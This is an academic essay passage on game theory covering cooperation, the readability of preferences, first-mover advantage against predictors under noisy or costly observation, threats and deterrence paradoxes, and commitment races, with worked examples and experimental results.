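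The same reasoning covers larger groups. Suppose several people each have a dollar to keep or put into a common pool, and every dollar in the pool pays 40 cents to each of them. In a group of four, contributing is rational if α times β is at least one half, but in a group of ten, one sixth is enough, because more people might notice a defector and withhold their own dollars. In price competition, by contrast, adding firms makes cooperation harder. Suppose the firm with the lowest price makes all the sales, the lowest allowed price is a tenth of the highest, and each firm thinks that each rival has a 60 percent chance of holding out for the highest price. With six or more firms, holding out can't be rational, because a single firm that charges less takes all the sales from those that hold out.

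As the formula predicts, people in experiments contribute more in larger groups, keep prices high less often when there are more competitors, and cooperate more in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the benefit of cooperation is higher or its cost is lower. Capraro and Halpern found that several rival theories each fail to predict at least one of these patterns. But a theory by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, also predicts them all, so the patterns don't show that fear of being noticed is the cause.

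Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found that about 90 percent of their subjects defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63 percent did when they didn't. Fear of detection could explain the difference. If Ann already knows Bob's choice, he can't change it when he notices her guilt, so she has no reason to fear detection. The result also fits people who treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar person will do, as evidential decision theory recommends, since they would learn nothing from their choice once they knew the other player's.

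Most of these experiments are anonymous and run over computers, so participants can't see each other's faces. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from daily life, where others can often tell when someone changes plans, into a laboratory where those beliefs are probably wrong. They cite studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people more generous. However, nobody had measured α, which they leave to future work. Charness's student participants, who also chose anonymously, broke most of their promises to cooperate, so any such belief they held was too weak to matter at those payoffs.

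### Whether readable preferences would survive

Evolution is another possible answer to Binmore's question about where dispositions come from. Suppose people pass on their preferences, act on them, and leave more descendants when their material payoffs are higher. If others can see Ann's preferences, they may treat her better because of them. A preference for keeping promises could then spread even though she gives up some material payoff each time she keeps one.

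Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya analysed this process in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), varying the chance that people see each other's preferences. When people always see them, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give the population a higher average payoff. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore unstable. If defectors get 1 each, newcomers who cooperate only with each other also get 1 against defectors, but get 3 when they meet. When people never see preferences, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For outcomes in which nobody randomises, these results mostly hold when people nearly always or almost never see preferences. The main exception is that even a slight chance of seeing preferences can destabilise some inefficient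 equilibria.

In this model, people see each other's preferences directly, so a cheat can't look like a cooperator. In 1990, Arthur Robson studied a less secure arrangement, in which newcomers recognise each other by a costless signal, a "secret handshake". In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the handshake produces cooperation only until defectors appear who can perform it too. In games like the stag hunt, a mimic gains nothing by cheating a partner who is hunting stag, so the better outcome can last.

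Some preferences would produce cooperation without any reading. *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions* (Alger and Lehmann, 2023) studies people who give some weight to their own interest and some to what would happen to them if the other party acted as they do. In Ann's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers her own payoff by 1, but if Bob did the same as her, she would gain 2 by cooperating, getting 3 instead of 1. She therefore cooperates if she gives the second consideration at least one third of the weight. But she would also cooperate with a known defector, and get nothing. Such people need to meet their own kind more often than they would by chance, or to recognise their partner's type and hold back when it differs from theirs, which Alger and Lehmann's model allows.

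## Firm demands against someone who can predict you

Being readable helped Parfit's traveller and Gauthier's constrained maximisers because it made their promises believable. It can also help someone who promises nothing and only wants a larger share. If Bob foresees what Ann will do and adjusts to it, she has in effect moved first. Economists would call her the leader and him the follower. Leaders often do better, so being good at prediction can leave a bargainer worse off.

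### Gaining from the other side's foresight

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) give a small example they call the commitment game. Ann plays left or right, and Bob plays up or down. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Bob plays up | Bob plays down |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays left | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Ann plays right | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Bob can't learn Ann's choice before making his own, she plays left, because it earns her 1 more than right whatever he does. Bob can work this out, so he plays down, and Ann gets 1 while Bob gets 2. If he does learn her choice first, he will answer left with down, which gives her 1, and right with up, which gives her 2. She therefore plays right, and Bob gets 1, half of what he earned without learning her choice.

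In Kovařík and colleagues' version, Bob can choose whether to simulate Ann, for example because he has her source code. Even so, having the option hurts him. If simulating is free, the old outcome is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. Simulating earns Bob as much as playing down if Ann plays left, and more if she ever plays right by mistake, so he may as well do it. Once he does, she prefers right. If someone paid him even a small amount to simulate, the old outcome would no longer be an equilibrium.

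The leader can gain more in the demand game. Announcing 9 didn't help Ann when Bob couldn't read her, but against a predictor she doesn't need to announce anything. The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2015 discussion by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, in which a person plays the demand game against an agent that can simulate him completely. He reasons that the agent will foresee a 9 and write 1, so he writes 9 and gets 9. Soares and Fallenstein found it uncomfortable that the better predictor ends up with less. The person is right to stop at 9, because if he wrote 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

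A causal decision theorist would reason differently if the agent had already written its number. He would name 9 if he expected that number to be 1 and 5 if he expected it to be 5, and the rules of the game don't determine which he should expect.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each would like the other to swerve. These payoffs rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Ann's first:

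| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Ann drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If Bob is omniscient and Ann knows it, she drives on. He foresees this and swerves, so she gets her best outcome and he gets his second worst. The political scientist Steven Brams (1983) called this the paradox of omniscience in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*. He looked for it in all 78 distinct games in which two players have two options each and strictly rank the four outcomes. In six of them, including Chicken, omniscience gives the other player her best outcome and the omniscient player a worse one, although neither has a dominant strategy (an option that is better whatever the other does). In two more games, the other player still does better than the omniscient player but gets only her second-best outcome, and both would prefer a different one. To reach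 it, she would have to make a choice that she knows he would foresee and exploit, so she doesn't make it.

Foresight doesn't always hurt the predictor. Suppose Ann and Bob want to spend the evening together, but she prefers the opera and he prefers football. Each gets 2 at their own favourite, 1 at the other's and 0 if they go to different places. In one equilibrium, both choose at random and often miss each other, so each averages only 2/3. If Bob can read Ann, she goes to the opera and he joins her, which gives him 1. As Kovařík and colleagues point out, whether reading helps or hurts the reader in games like this depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. The leader's advantage also requires some shared interest. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the ability to read never hurts the reader and never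 helps the other side. For instance, if Bob wins a dollar from Ann by guessing her number and loses one to her otherwise, she is better off if he can't predict it.

### Predictors who are sometimes wrong

Driving on is risky for Ann if Bob might not foresee it. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) works out how accurate a predictor has to be. Suppose Bob predicts her choice correctly with probability p, whichever option she picks, and always acts on his forecast. Driving on gives her 4 if he is right and 1 if he is wrong. Swerving gives her 2 if he is right, because he then drives on, and 3 if he is wrong. Driving on is better for her if 4p + (1 − p) > 2p + 3(1 − p), which is true for any p above one half.

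Let g be how much better the bold option is than the cautious one when the predictor is right, and l how much worse it is when he is wrong. If both are positive, Ann should be bold when p is at least l/(l + g). In Chicken with ranks as payoffs, g and l are both 2, so the threshold is 50 percent. If a crash counts as −20 instead of 1, l rises to 23 and the threshold to 92 percent. In the demand game, suppose Ann is choosing between 9 and 5, and Bob's only possible mistake is to confuse the two. Naming 5 always earns her 5, while naming 9 earns her 9 if Bob predicts correctly and nothing if he doesn't, so she should name 9 if he is right more than five-ninths of the time.

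Brams and Kilgour are mainly interested in games where prediction helps both sides. They looked for non-equilibrium outcomes that each side ranks first or second and that no other outcome beats for both. Of the 57 games in which no outcome is best for both players, eight have such an outcome and a predictor who can bring it about. In all eight, the predictor has no dominant strategy, so his choice depends on his forecast. Five of the eight have no equilibrium unless the players randomise. In the other three, the predicted party has a dominant strategy, and if she follows it, both players do worse than they could.

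One of those three is their model of the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, with Iran's payoff first:

| | Israel does not attack | Israel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Iran does not develop weapons | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Iran develops weapons | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

Developing weapons is Iran's dominant strategy, and Israel's best reply is to attack, which gives Iran 2 and Israel 3. If Israel predicts Iran's choice correctly with probability p, Iran gets 3p + (1 − p) from refraining and 2p + 4(1 − p) from developing, so it should refrain if p is at least three-quarters. If Iran valued an undisturbed weapons programme at 9 instead of 4, p would have to be at least eight-ninths. In the five games without an equilibrium in fixed choices, the threshold is one half when ranks are used as payoffs. The Prisoner's Dilemma isn't among the eight, because a predictor who would defect whatever he predicted gives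 the other side no reason to cooperate.

Here the predictor gets his favourite outcome and the predicted party gets her second favourite, so being predicted helps her only compared with what she would otherwise have got. Prediction errors also do harm, since with probability 1 − p Israel attacks a country that has refrained.

Brams and Kilgour use this game to explain why Israel did not attack Iran between 2012 and 2015, and a similar one to explain how the Cuban missile crisis ended. In the second game, the United States predicts that a blockade will make the Soviet Union withdraw its missiles. These cases illustrate the games more than they test them, because Brams and Kilgour chose the rankings partly from leaders' statements, inferred from Israel's restraint that it had good intelligence, and did not estimate p in either case. The Soviet leadership also decided after seeing the blockade,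 as Brams and Kilgour acknowledge, so the Americans did not have to respond to a forecast alone.

### What the predicted party needs

Ann gains from Bob's foresight only if she knows about it. If he secretly predicts her move in the commitment game, she plays left as usual, he plays down, and he still gets 2. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, make the same point about a firm that sees its rival's output before setting its own. The firm is worse off because the rival knows it can see this. So a good predictor in these games has reason to hide the ability, whereas a predictor in Parfit's desert would want travellers to know about it.

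Bob also has to respond to his forecast. If he were known to choose down regardless of what he foresaw, Ann would go back to choosing left. But he would have to commit to that himself, and if both parties try to commit first, they can end up in the crash they both wanted to avoid.

Finally, Ann must not revise her choice after Bob has responded to it. In Chicken and the demand game she has no reason to, because driving on is her best reply to his swerving and 9 is her best reply to his 1. But in the commitment game, once Bob has played up, she can raise her payoff from 2 to 3 by switching from right to left. If she is a straightforward maximiser who can still change her mind, he will foresee the switch and play down, so she gets 1. Like Parfit's traveller, she would gain from a disposition to stick to her choice. A program that runs as written avoids this problem because it can't switch.

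### How a small error removes the advantage

The predictors in these examples act on their forecasts, which is sensible when the forecasts are perfect but less clearly so when they can be wrong. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) studied followers who see the leader's move imperfectly and found that even a slight chance of error eliminates the first mover's advantage. The same logic applies when followers predict the move instead of seeing it.

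His argument concerns pure strategies, in which nobody randomises. Suppose Bob misreads Ann one time in a hundred, and both know this. Then the commitment game has no equilibrium in which Ann always plays right. In equilibrium, each player's belief about the other's strategy is correct, so Bob would be certain that she plays right. If he read her as playing left, he would put it down to error, so he would play up whatever he read. Ann would then get 3 by playing left and only 2 by playing right, so she would switch.

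Always playing left can be an equilibrium strategy for Ann. Bob is then certain of left and plays down whatever he reads. Ann would get 0 by playing right, since he would dismiss a reading of right as a mistake. This is the only pure equilibrium, and it is the one they would reach if he couldn't read her at all, with 1 for Ann and 2 for Bob. The same holds even if he makes only one mistake in a million. The argument fails only if his readings are never wrong, because a reading of left would then prove that Ann had switched from right to left.

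This weakens Brams and Kilgour's account of Iran. If Israel's forecasts are right 80 percent of the time and Israel is certain that Iran will refrain, it should treat a forecast of weapons as a mistake and not attack. The same is true if Israel is only nearly certain. If it initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Iran is developing weapons, a forecast of weapons raises the chance to about 31 percent, but with these payoffs an attack makes sense only above 50 percent. Iran could then develop weapons without fear of attack. The threshold of three-quarters applies only if Israel acts on its forecasts without considering how likely they are to be right.

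Noise does less damage in the demand game. A 9–1 split is already an equilibrium when neither player can predict the other, and it remains one if Bob sometimes misreads Ann. But a 5–5 split is also an equilibrium under noise, because if Bob is certain that Ann will demand 5, he will dismiss a reading of 9 as an error. Ann has a reason to expect 9–1, her favourite split, when Bob predicts her perfectly, but in pure strategies she loses that reason if there is even a small chance of error.

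Many economists doubt that Bagwell's conclusion describes how people behave. Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, gives the example of an employer who expects a certain effort from a worker. Output matches effort except one time in 10,000, when it is one unit lower. Under standard theory, an employer who sees the lower output still believes that the worker made the expected effort and was unlucky. Kim thinks it more reasonable to suspect that the worker did less. He proposes that followers may abandon their equilibrium beliefs when they see something those beliefs make very unlikely, and shows that this restores the leader's advantage.

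The kind of error the follower makes also matters. Bagwell's follower misreads the leader. In a market game analysed by Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, the follower may see nothing but is never mistaken, like the readers in Bachi and colleagues' model. If he sees the leader's output less than two-thirds of the time, the only pure equilibrium is the one without an advantage, and if he sees it at least three-quarters of the time, the leader gets her full advantage. In the commitment game the threshold is one half. If Bob reads Ann with probability p and otherwise plays up because he expects right, switching to left earns her p + 3(1 − p), which is no more than 2 if p is at least one half. Because Bob knows when he has failed to read Ann, he can trust what he does see, so her choice still affects his.

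A forecast may also be correct but vague. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* considers a leader who can commit only to a set of actions, not a single one. If the available sets are consecutive ranges, such as "between 6 and 9", her payoff lies between what she would get by moving first and what she would get if both players moved at once. With other kinds of sets, she may do worse than if both had moved at once.

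### Restoring it by being slightly unpredictable

Bagwell's argument depends on Bob being certain of Ann's strategy, so she can avoid its conclusion by leaving him in some doubt. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium, one with some randomising, that is close to the leader's preferred outcome when the error is small.

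In the commitment game, Ann usually plays right but occasionally plays left. When Bob reads right, he plays up. When he reads left, he can't tell whether he has misread her or she has played left. Ann plays left just often enough to make him indifferent between up and down after he reads left, and he then plays down just often enough to make her indifferent between left and right. If e is the chance of a misreading, she plays right with probability 2(1 − e)/(2 − e), and after reading left he plays down with probability 1/(2 − 4e).

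| Bob's accuracy | Ann plays right | Bob plays down after reading left | Ann's average payoff | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86% | 100% | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 89% | 83% | 1.67 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 95% | 63% | 1.88 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 51% | 1.99 | 0.995 |

Below 75 percent accuracy this equilibrium doesn't exist, because Bob can't punish left reliably enough even if he always plays down when he reads left. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the same limit for Bagwell's own example, in which the leader gets 5 by committing and 4 otherwise.

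The equilibrium sounds artificial, since Ann has no reason to randomise in exactly these proportions. But Bob's doubt can also come from not knowing what sort of person she is. Suppose he is 90 percent accurate and a few people in her position always play left, perhaps because it never occurs to them that anyone could read them. If they make up more than about 5 percent of the population, a reading of left is likely enough to be true that Bob does best to play down. If Ann understands the situation, she then gets 1.8 on average from right and 1.2 from left, so she plays right without randomising. With 99 percent accuracy, half a percent of such people is enough. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue on similar grounds that the advantage should survive in practice, because followers are hardly ever completely sure what a leader will do. This seems the strongest reply to Bagwell, whose follower would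 ignore almost any evidence.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to any number of leaders and followers. They found that, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, players can still nearly reach at least one of the outcomes that would be reasonable without noise when the noise is small.

People may not play an equilibrium even if it exists. At 90 percent accuracy the commitment game has three equilibria: the one in the table, Bagwell's, and one in which Ann plays right only 18 percent of the time and averages about 1.13. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory for choosing among equilibria that selects the one favouring the leader. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, instead modelled players who learn or evolve over time. Under almost all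 the processes they tried, players could settle on the equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage, and they often did.

### When the follower has to pay to look

Predicting someone usually takes effort. If Bob must pay to read Ann, a problem like Bagwell's arises even when the reading is perfect. If he were certain that she would play right, he would save his money and play up, and she would then switch to left. So no pure equilibrium gives her the advantage, however small the fee.

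Randomising helps here too. Suppose reading Ann lowers Bob's payoff by 0.1. In one equilibrium, he reads her half the time and otherwise plays up, while she plays left 5 percent of the time, which gives him just enough reason to keep reading her. She averages 2, as if he always read her for free, and he averages 0.95. There is still an equilibrium in which she always plays left and he never reads her. Felix Várdy showed in 2004 that games with a finite number of options generally follow this pattern.

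But mixing may be impossible when the leader can choose any amount on a continuous scale. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies rivals who spend money to win a prize. Suppose two lobbies compete over a law worth $150,000 to the first and $100,000 to the second, and each lobby's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If they choose at the same time, they spend $36,000 and $24,000, and the first expects to gain $54,000. If the second sees the first's spending before choosing its own, the first spends $56,250, which leads the second to spend only $18,750 and raises the first's expected gain to $56,250.

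Now suppose the second lobby must pay a dollar to look. For any given chance that it will look, one level of spending is strictly best for the first lobby, so the first lobby has no reason to randomise. The second lobby can work out that level without looking, so it keeps its dollar. Knowing that nobody will look, the first lobby goes back to spending $36,000 and loses its whole advantage. The second lobby's expected gain rises from $6,250 to $16,000 because looking is no longer free.

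Morgan and Várdy find that the advantage survives if the result of the leader's effort depends partly on luck and the follower can pay to see that result. A long jumper may know exactly how hard her rival will try and still want to know how far he jumped. If the cost is small enough, she looks, so his effort can influence hers. Their later paper, *The Fragility of Commitment*, finds that a small cost of looking also removes the advantage in standard models of competition between firms. The advantage returns if players sometimes make mistakes, for much the same reason as in the long jump.

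A follower may also be able to buy more or less precise information about the leader's spending. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse shows that there is then an equilibrium in which a leader who is the favourite to win keeps her whole advantage. She randomises her spending in that equilibrium, and Pelosse suggests thinking of her as having a trusted party do this for her. Without such an arrangement, she might again be tempted to pick her single best level of spending.

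### What people did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim on students in Berlin. Their game has the structure of the commitment game. The leader would earn 4.80 German marks by committing successfully and 3.20 in Bagwell's equilibrium, where the follower ignores what he learns. In one treatment followers saw the leader's actual choice. In the others, they got a report that had a 1 or 10 percent chance of being false. The leader drew one of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the report was false. Each student kept the same role and never met the same partner twice. The table shows how many leaders chose the committing move.

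| Chance of a false report | Leaders | First round | Fifth round | Tenth round | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 14 | – | 77% |
| 1% | 20 | 13 | 19 | – | 83% |
| 10% | 20 | 7 | 14 | – | 51% |
| 10%, longer session | 11 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 71% |

Noticeable noise discouraged leaders at first, as Bagwell's result would suggest, but most of them learned to commit anyway. They could do so because followers believed the reports. In the noisy treatments, followers who received a report of the committing move played against it in only 16 of 212 cases, about as rarely as those who saw the move itself. In Bagwell's equilibrium, they would have done so every time. Leaders committed less often with no noise than with 1 percent noise. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom, because the students they watched understood the simpler game by the second round and then seemed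 to try something different for the sake of it.

The results also roughly match van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium for this game, in which leaders commit 99 percent of the time with 1 percent noise and 90 percent with 10 percent noise. By the last round, 19 of 20 leaders committed with 1 percent noise and 9 of 11 with 10 percent noise. But so few followers received a report of the other move that Huck and Müller could hardly test whether followers randomised as the theory requires. When *Perfect versus imperfect observability* appeared in a journal, its abstract kept the finding against Bagwell but no longer mentioned support for the mixed equilibrium. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that leaders noticed followers were treating a report that was usually right as if it were always right.

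## Threats, and what happens when both sides can predict

Once Bob had foreseen Ann's demand for 9 and given way, she had nothing more to do. For a threat to work, Bob has to believe more. Ann says she will do something that hurts them both if he doesn't give way, so he has to predict what she would do in a situation they both want to avoid.

### How a threat differs from a promise

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) pairs the story of the two harvests with one about two farms on a lane. Ann's farm is nearer the public road than Bob's, and they have always shared the upkeep of the stretch they both use. Bob realises that Ann would have to maintain it even without him, so he plans to stop paying. She threatens to let the lane fall to ruin if he does. Suppose a usable lane is worth $5,000 a year to each of them and costs $2,000 to maintain. If they share the cost, each gains $4,000. If Ann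 pays for everything, she gains $3,000 and Bob gains $5,000. If nobody pays, neither gains anything.

Unlike a promise, a threat doesn't have to be carried out if it works. Once Bob has helped with Ann's harvest, she has to spend a day on his to keep her promise. But if he goes on paying because she threatened to ruin the lane, she never has to ruin it. If the threat fails, carrying it out costs her $3,000 and gets her nothing. Gauthier doesn't count every conditional refusal as a threat. For example, "If you don't help with my harvest, I won't help with yours" is not one, because once Bob has refused, Ann loses nothing by refusing too.

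If Ann is a straightforward maximiser and Bob can predict her reliably, she cannot bluff him. He foresees that she will maintain the lane alone, so he stops paying. If she is translucent, her bluff may work. Bob gains by stopping only if he thinks the chance that she will carry out the threat is below 20 percent. Suppose half the people who make such threats mean them. If Bob can tell real threats from bluffs with 75 percent accuracy, a threat that looks like a bluff still has a 25 percent chance of being real, so he keeps paying. At 90 percent accuracy the chance is only 10 percent, and the bluff fails. The worse the threatened harm, the more accurately Bob must read her before he can safely stop paying.

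### The deterrence paradox

Gregory Kavka, who later devised the toxin puzzle, described the hardest case in 1978. In MacIntosh's version, from *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, the leader of a superpower faces an enemy who may launch a nuclear attack. The enemy can see her character, so only a sincere intention to retaliate will deter him. She wants as little harm as possible to anyone, and because this is a single encounter, retaliating would not deter later attacks.

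Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million. The chance of an attack is 50 percent if the country's leader doesn't intend to retaliate and 5 percent if she does. Forming the intention therefore cuts expected deaths from 50 million to 10 million. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating only adds 100 million deaths, so she has an excellent reason to intend to retaliate and would have no reason to do it. In the toxin puzzle, someone who sincerely intends to drink the toxin expects to have to drink it. The leader will probably never have to retaliate, which makes the intention more attractive, but retaliating would be far worse than drinking the toxin.

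In 1984 Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form an intention to retaliate, it is rational to act on it. The philosopher David Lewis agreed that forming the intention could be rational but denied that retaliating would be. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit replies that the policy doesn't require the acts. The leader's intention protects the country, and retaliation is an unwelcome side effect of having it. She can think it right to have an intention that might lead her to retaliate and still think retaliating irrational, much as a patient can accept a treatment without having reason to welcome its side effects.

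### Gauthier's second theory

By 1994 Gauthier had given up his defence of deterrence. His new test compares carrying out a commitment with never having made it. Suppose Ann gets Bob's help with her harvest by promising to help with his. If his help is worth $3,000 to her and returning it costs her $1,000, she is $2,000 better off keeping her promise than if she had never made it.

| | Ann never committed herself | She carries out the commitment | She backs out |
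|---|---|---|---|
| Bob has helped with her harvest | $0 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Bob has ignored her threat about the lane | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |

Ann would gain by backing out in both cases. But returning the help still leaves her better off than if she had offered nothing, while ruining the lane leaves her worse off than if she had never threatened. Gauthier concludes that she should keep the assurance and drop the threat. If she knows she would drop it, she cannot sincerely make the threat. He treats the two cases differently because when a threat fails, Ann learns that she was wrong to think making it would improve her life. She learns no such thing from having to return Bob's help, since that means the assurance worked.

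The test also rules out some useful promises. In Gauthier's example, Ann gets 5 if Bob doesn't help her. If they help each other, she has an 80 percent chance of getting 8 and a 20 percent chance of getting 0, so she expects 6.4 and would like to promise to help Bob. But if she is unlucky, keeping her promise would leave her worse off than if she had never made it, so she would break it. The most she can promise is to help if she is lucky. Bob gets 10 if they help each other, 9 if he stays at home, and nothing if he alone helps. Since Ann has only an 80 percent chance of being lucky, he would expect 8 from helping her, so he stays at home.

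Gauthier avoids this problem by judging whole policies. Suppose a firm's policy of punishing price cuts has saved it $9 million by deterring rivals, and punishing one who wasn't deterred would cost $4 million. The firm would still be $5 million better off than without the policy, so punishing passes the test. Promises that sometimes turn out badly can pass in the same way. An "apocalyptic threat", as Gauthier calls it, fails because carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off than if she had never adopted the policy, so the nuclear leader is left without her deterrent. He adds that threats may make sense only against people who are not fully rational, since the rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resisting.

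MacIntosh objects that the leader accepts a large risk of disaster to avoid a small one. With the figures above, she accepts an average of 50 million deaths rather than run a 5 percent risk of a worse catastrophe. He also finds the theory's advice contradictory. If she could have herself brainwashed into wanting revenge, the theory would recommend that act because it serves her aims, but it would give her an intention the theory forbids.

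MacIntosh also objects to Gauthier's account of promises, arguing that once Bob has helped, Ann would do best to drop the intention that persuaded him. Critics of constrained maximisation object on the same ground. Gauthier suggested in correspondence that someone who revised her commitments like this would not be deliberating in the most useful way, since everyone would know not to trust her word. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks this happens to anyone whose desires stay the same.

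His remedy is for the leader to change her desires before making the threat, so that she wants to retaliate only if deterrence fails. She would then retaliate because she wanted to, and her enemy could see that she would. This is consistent, but few people can change what they want because the change would be useful. The remedy also makes threats as rational as promises, for Bob as well as for Ann.

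### A target who won't give in

If Ann can predict that Bob will never yield, she has no reason to threaten him, because she would either ruin the lane for nothing or back down. A known policy of ignoring threats can therefore protect a target without any loss to him, as long as the people who might threaten him act on their predictions.

But Ann's policy may be just as fixed. If she has committed to carrying out this threat whatever Bob is like, and he has committed to ignoring it, they lose the lane. Each does best when the other adjusts. It helps to be the only predictable one, but when both are predictable and neither will bend, they foresee the loss and still don't avoid it.

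Like the threatener, the target must decide whether to stick to a policy when it has gone wrong. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island. One threatens to set off a bomb whenever he wants something, and the other escapes slavery by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second gives him a coconut. Gauthier once held that the second man should still refuse. He later said that the man needn't stick to a disposition once he knows it has made his life go worse. In response, Parfit adds that the disposition had saved the man's life earlier, and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. On Gauthier's revised view, the man should still refuse and die, because the disposition has done him good on balance. Parfit finds it hard to see why a past benefit should be a reason to die now.

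Parfit was objecting to Gauthier's theory of dispositions, not to *Assure and Threaten*, but the same objection can also be made against the firm with the pricing policy. The firm already has the $9 million, so if punishing this rival won't deter the next one, doing so only loses the firm $4 million.

### Refusing some of the time

A bargainer can respond to an unfair demand by accepting it with some probability. Suppose Ann demands 9 out of 10 and Bob can only accept the remaining 1 or leave them both with nothing. He thinks 5 each is fair. If he always accepts, everyone will demand 9 from him, and if he always refuses, he gets nothing from anyone who won't back down. He can instead accept with a probability just under 5/9. Demanding 9 then earns Ann slightly less than 5 on average, so she would have done better to ask for 5.

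| Ann demands | Bob accepts with probability just under | Bob's average share | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6 | 3.3 | 17% |
| 7 | 5/7 | 2.1 | 29% |
| 8 | 5/8 | 1.3 | 38% |
| 9 | 5/9 | 0.6 | 44% |

Bob needs to refuse less often when a refusal hurts Ann more. In a game of Chicken where a crash is worth −20 to each driver, suppose both get 3 if they both swerve, while Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 2 if only he swerves. If Ann commits to going straight and Bob refuses to swerve 5 percent of the time, she averages 2.8, less than the 3 she could have had if both swerved. Bob averages 0.9, compared with −20 if he always refused.

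The policy leaves Bob worse off against anyone it doesn't deter. A person who demands 9 out of habit will keep doing so, and 44 percent of the time Bob will refuse and lose his 1 without any benefit. Each refusal is also a small threat of his own, since he loses by it and its only purpose is to discourage the demand. Ann has to believe that he will refuse when the dice roll requires it, even though he would gain by accepting. By Gauthier's test, a single refusal is irrational, and only a policy of refusing could be justified.

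Bob also needs to know what Ann stands to gain. If she has made a side bet that pays her 4 when she gets her 9, the demand is worth 13 to her, and she averages 7.2 if he accepts it five times in nine. To keep her average below 5, he would have to accept less than 5/13 of the time. If he knows nothing about her payoffs, he can be sure of not rewarding her only if he refuses every time.

Above all, the policy needs a standard of fairness but doesn't supply one. If Ann and Bob each honestly believe they deserve 7, Bob thinks Ann's fair share is 3. When she asks for 7, he accepts less than 3/7 of the time, so they fail to agree in more than 57 percent of cases, although neither is trying to exploit the other. They may also disagree about who is making the threat. Bob could describe Ann's warning about the lane as extortion, while she would say she was only asking him to pay his half.

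Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a version without randomness. You may accept a deal that you think is unfair, but only if the other side also gets less than it would have got from the fair one. In his example, you think 12 each is fair, and both sides get 8 if they can't agree. His rule has you refuse a deal that gives you 9 and the other side 14, but you can accept one that gives you 10 and the other side 11, because the other side would have got more from 12 each. This gives nobody a reason to exaggerate what they deserve, and two honest people who disagree can still do better than 8. But Yudkowsky starts by assuming a "magical" definition of the fair outcome. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited, and these sets may differ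 between players.

A reader replying to Yudkowsky's post suggested that each side should get what the other thinks it deserves. If Ann thinks 6–4 in her favour is fair and Bob thinks 5–5 is, she gets 5 and he gets 4, so they waste only 1 of the 10. Neither can gain by claiming to deserve more, but another reader pointed out that a spiteful player could do so to cut the other's share without reducing its own.

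### Racing to commit

Suppose Ann and Bob can each predict the other and bind themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that they will hurry to commit. He considers agents who choose acts entirely for their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents are "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and also "cowards", because they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation matters more. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does. An agent moves second if, when it chooses, it already knows or has worked out what the other has committed to, regardless of who acts earlier in time. So each would rather fix its policy before learning much about the other, or even before thinking much about what the other is likely to do.

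The demand game shows how strong the incentive to commit can be. Suppose Ann and Bob can each either commit to demanding 9 without knowing what the other has done, or wait and see whether the other has committed. Someone who commits gets 9 if the other waits and nothing if the other also commits. Someone who waits gets 1 if the other commits and 5 if both wait. If the chance that the other commits is c, committing earns 9(1 − c) on average and waiting earns c + 5(1 − c), so committing is better whenever c is below 80 percent. If the two are in the same position and reason alike, the equilibrium is for each to commit 80 percent of the time. Both then commit, and get nothing, in 64 percent of cases. Each averages 1.8, compared with the 5 each would get if both waited.

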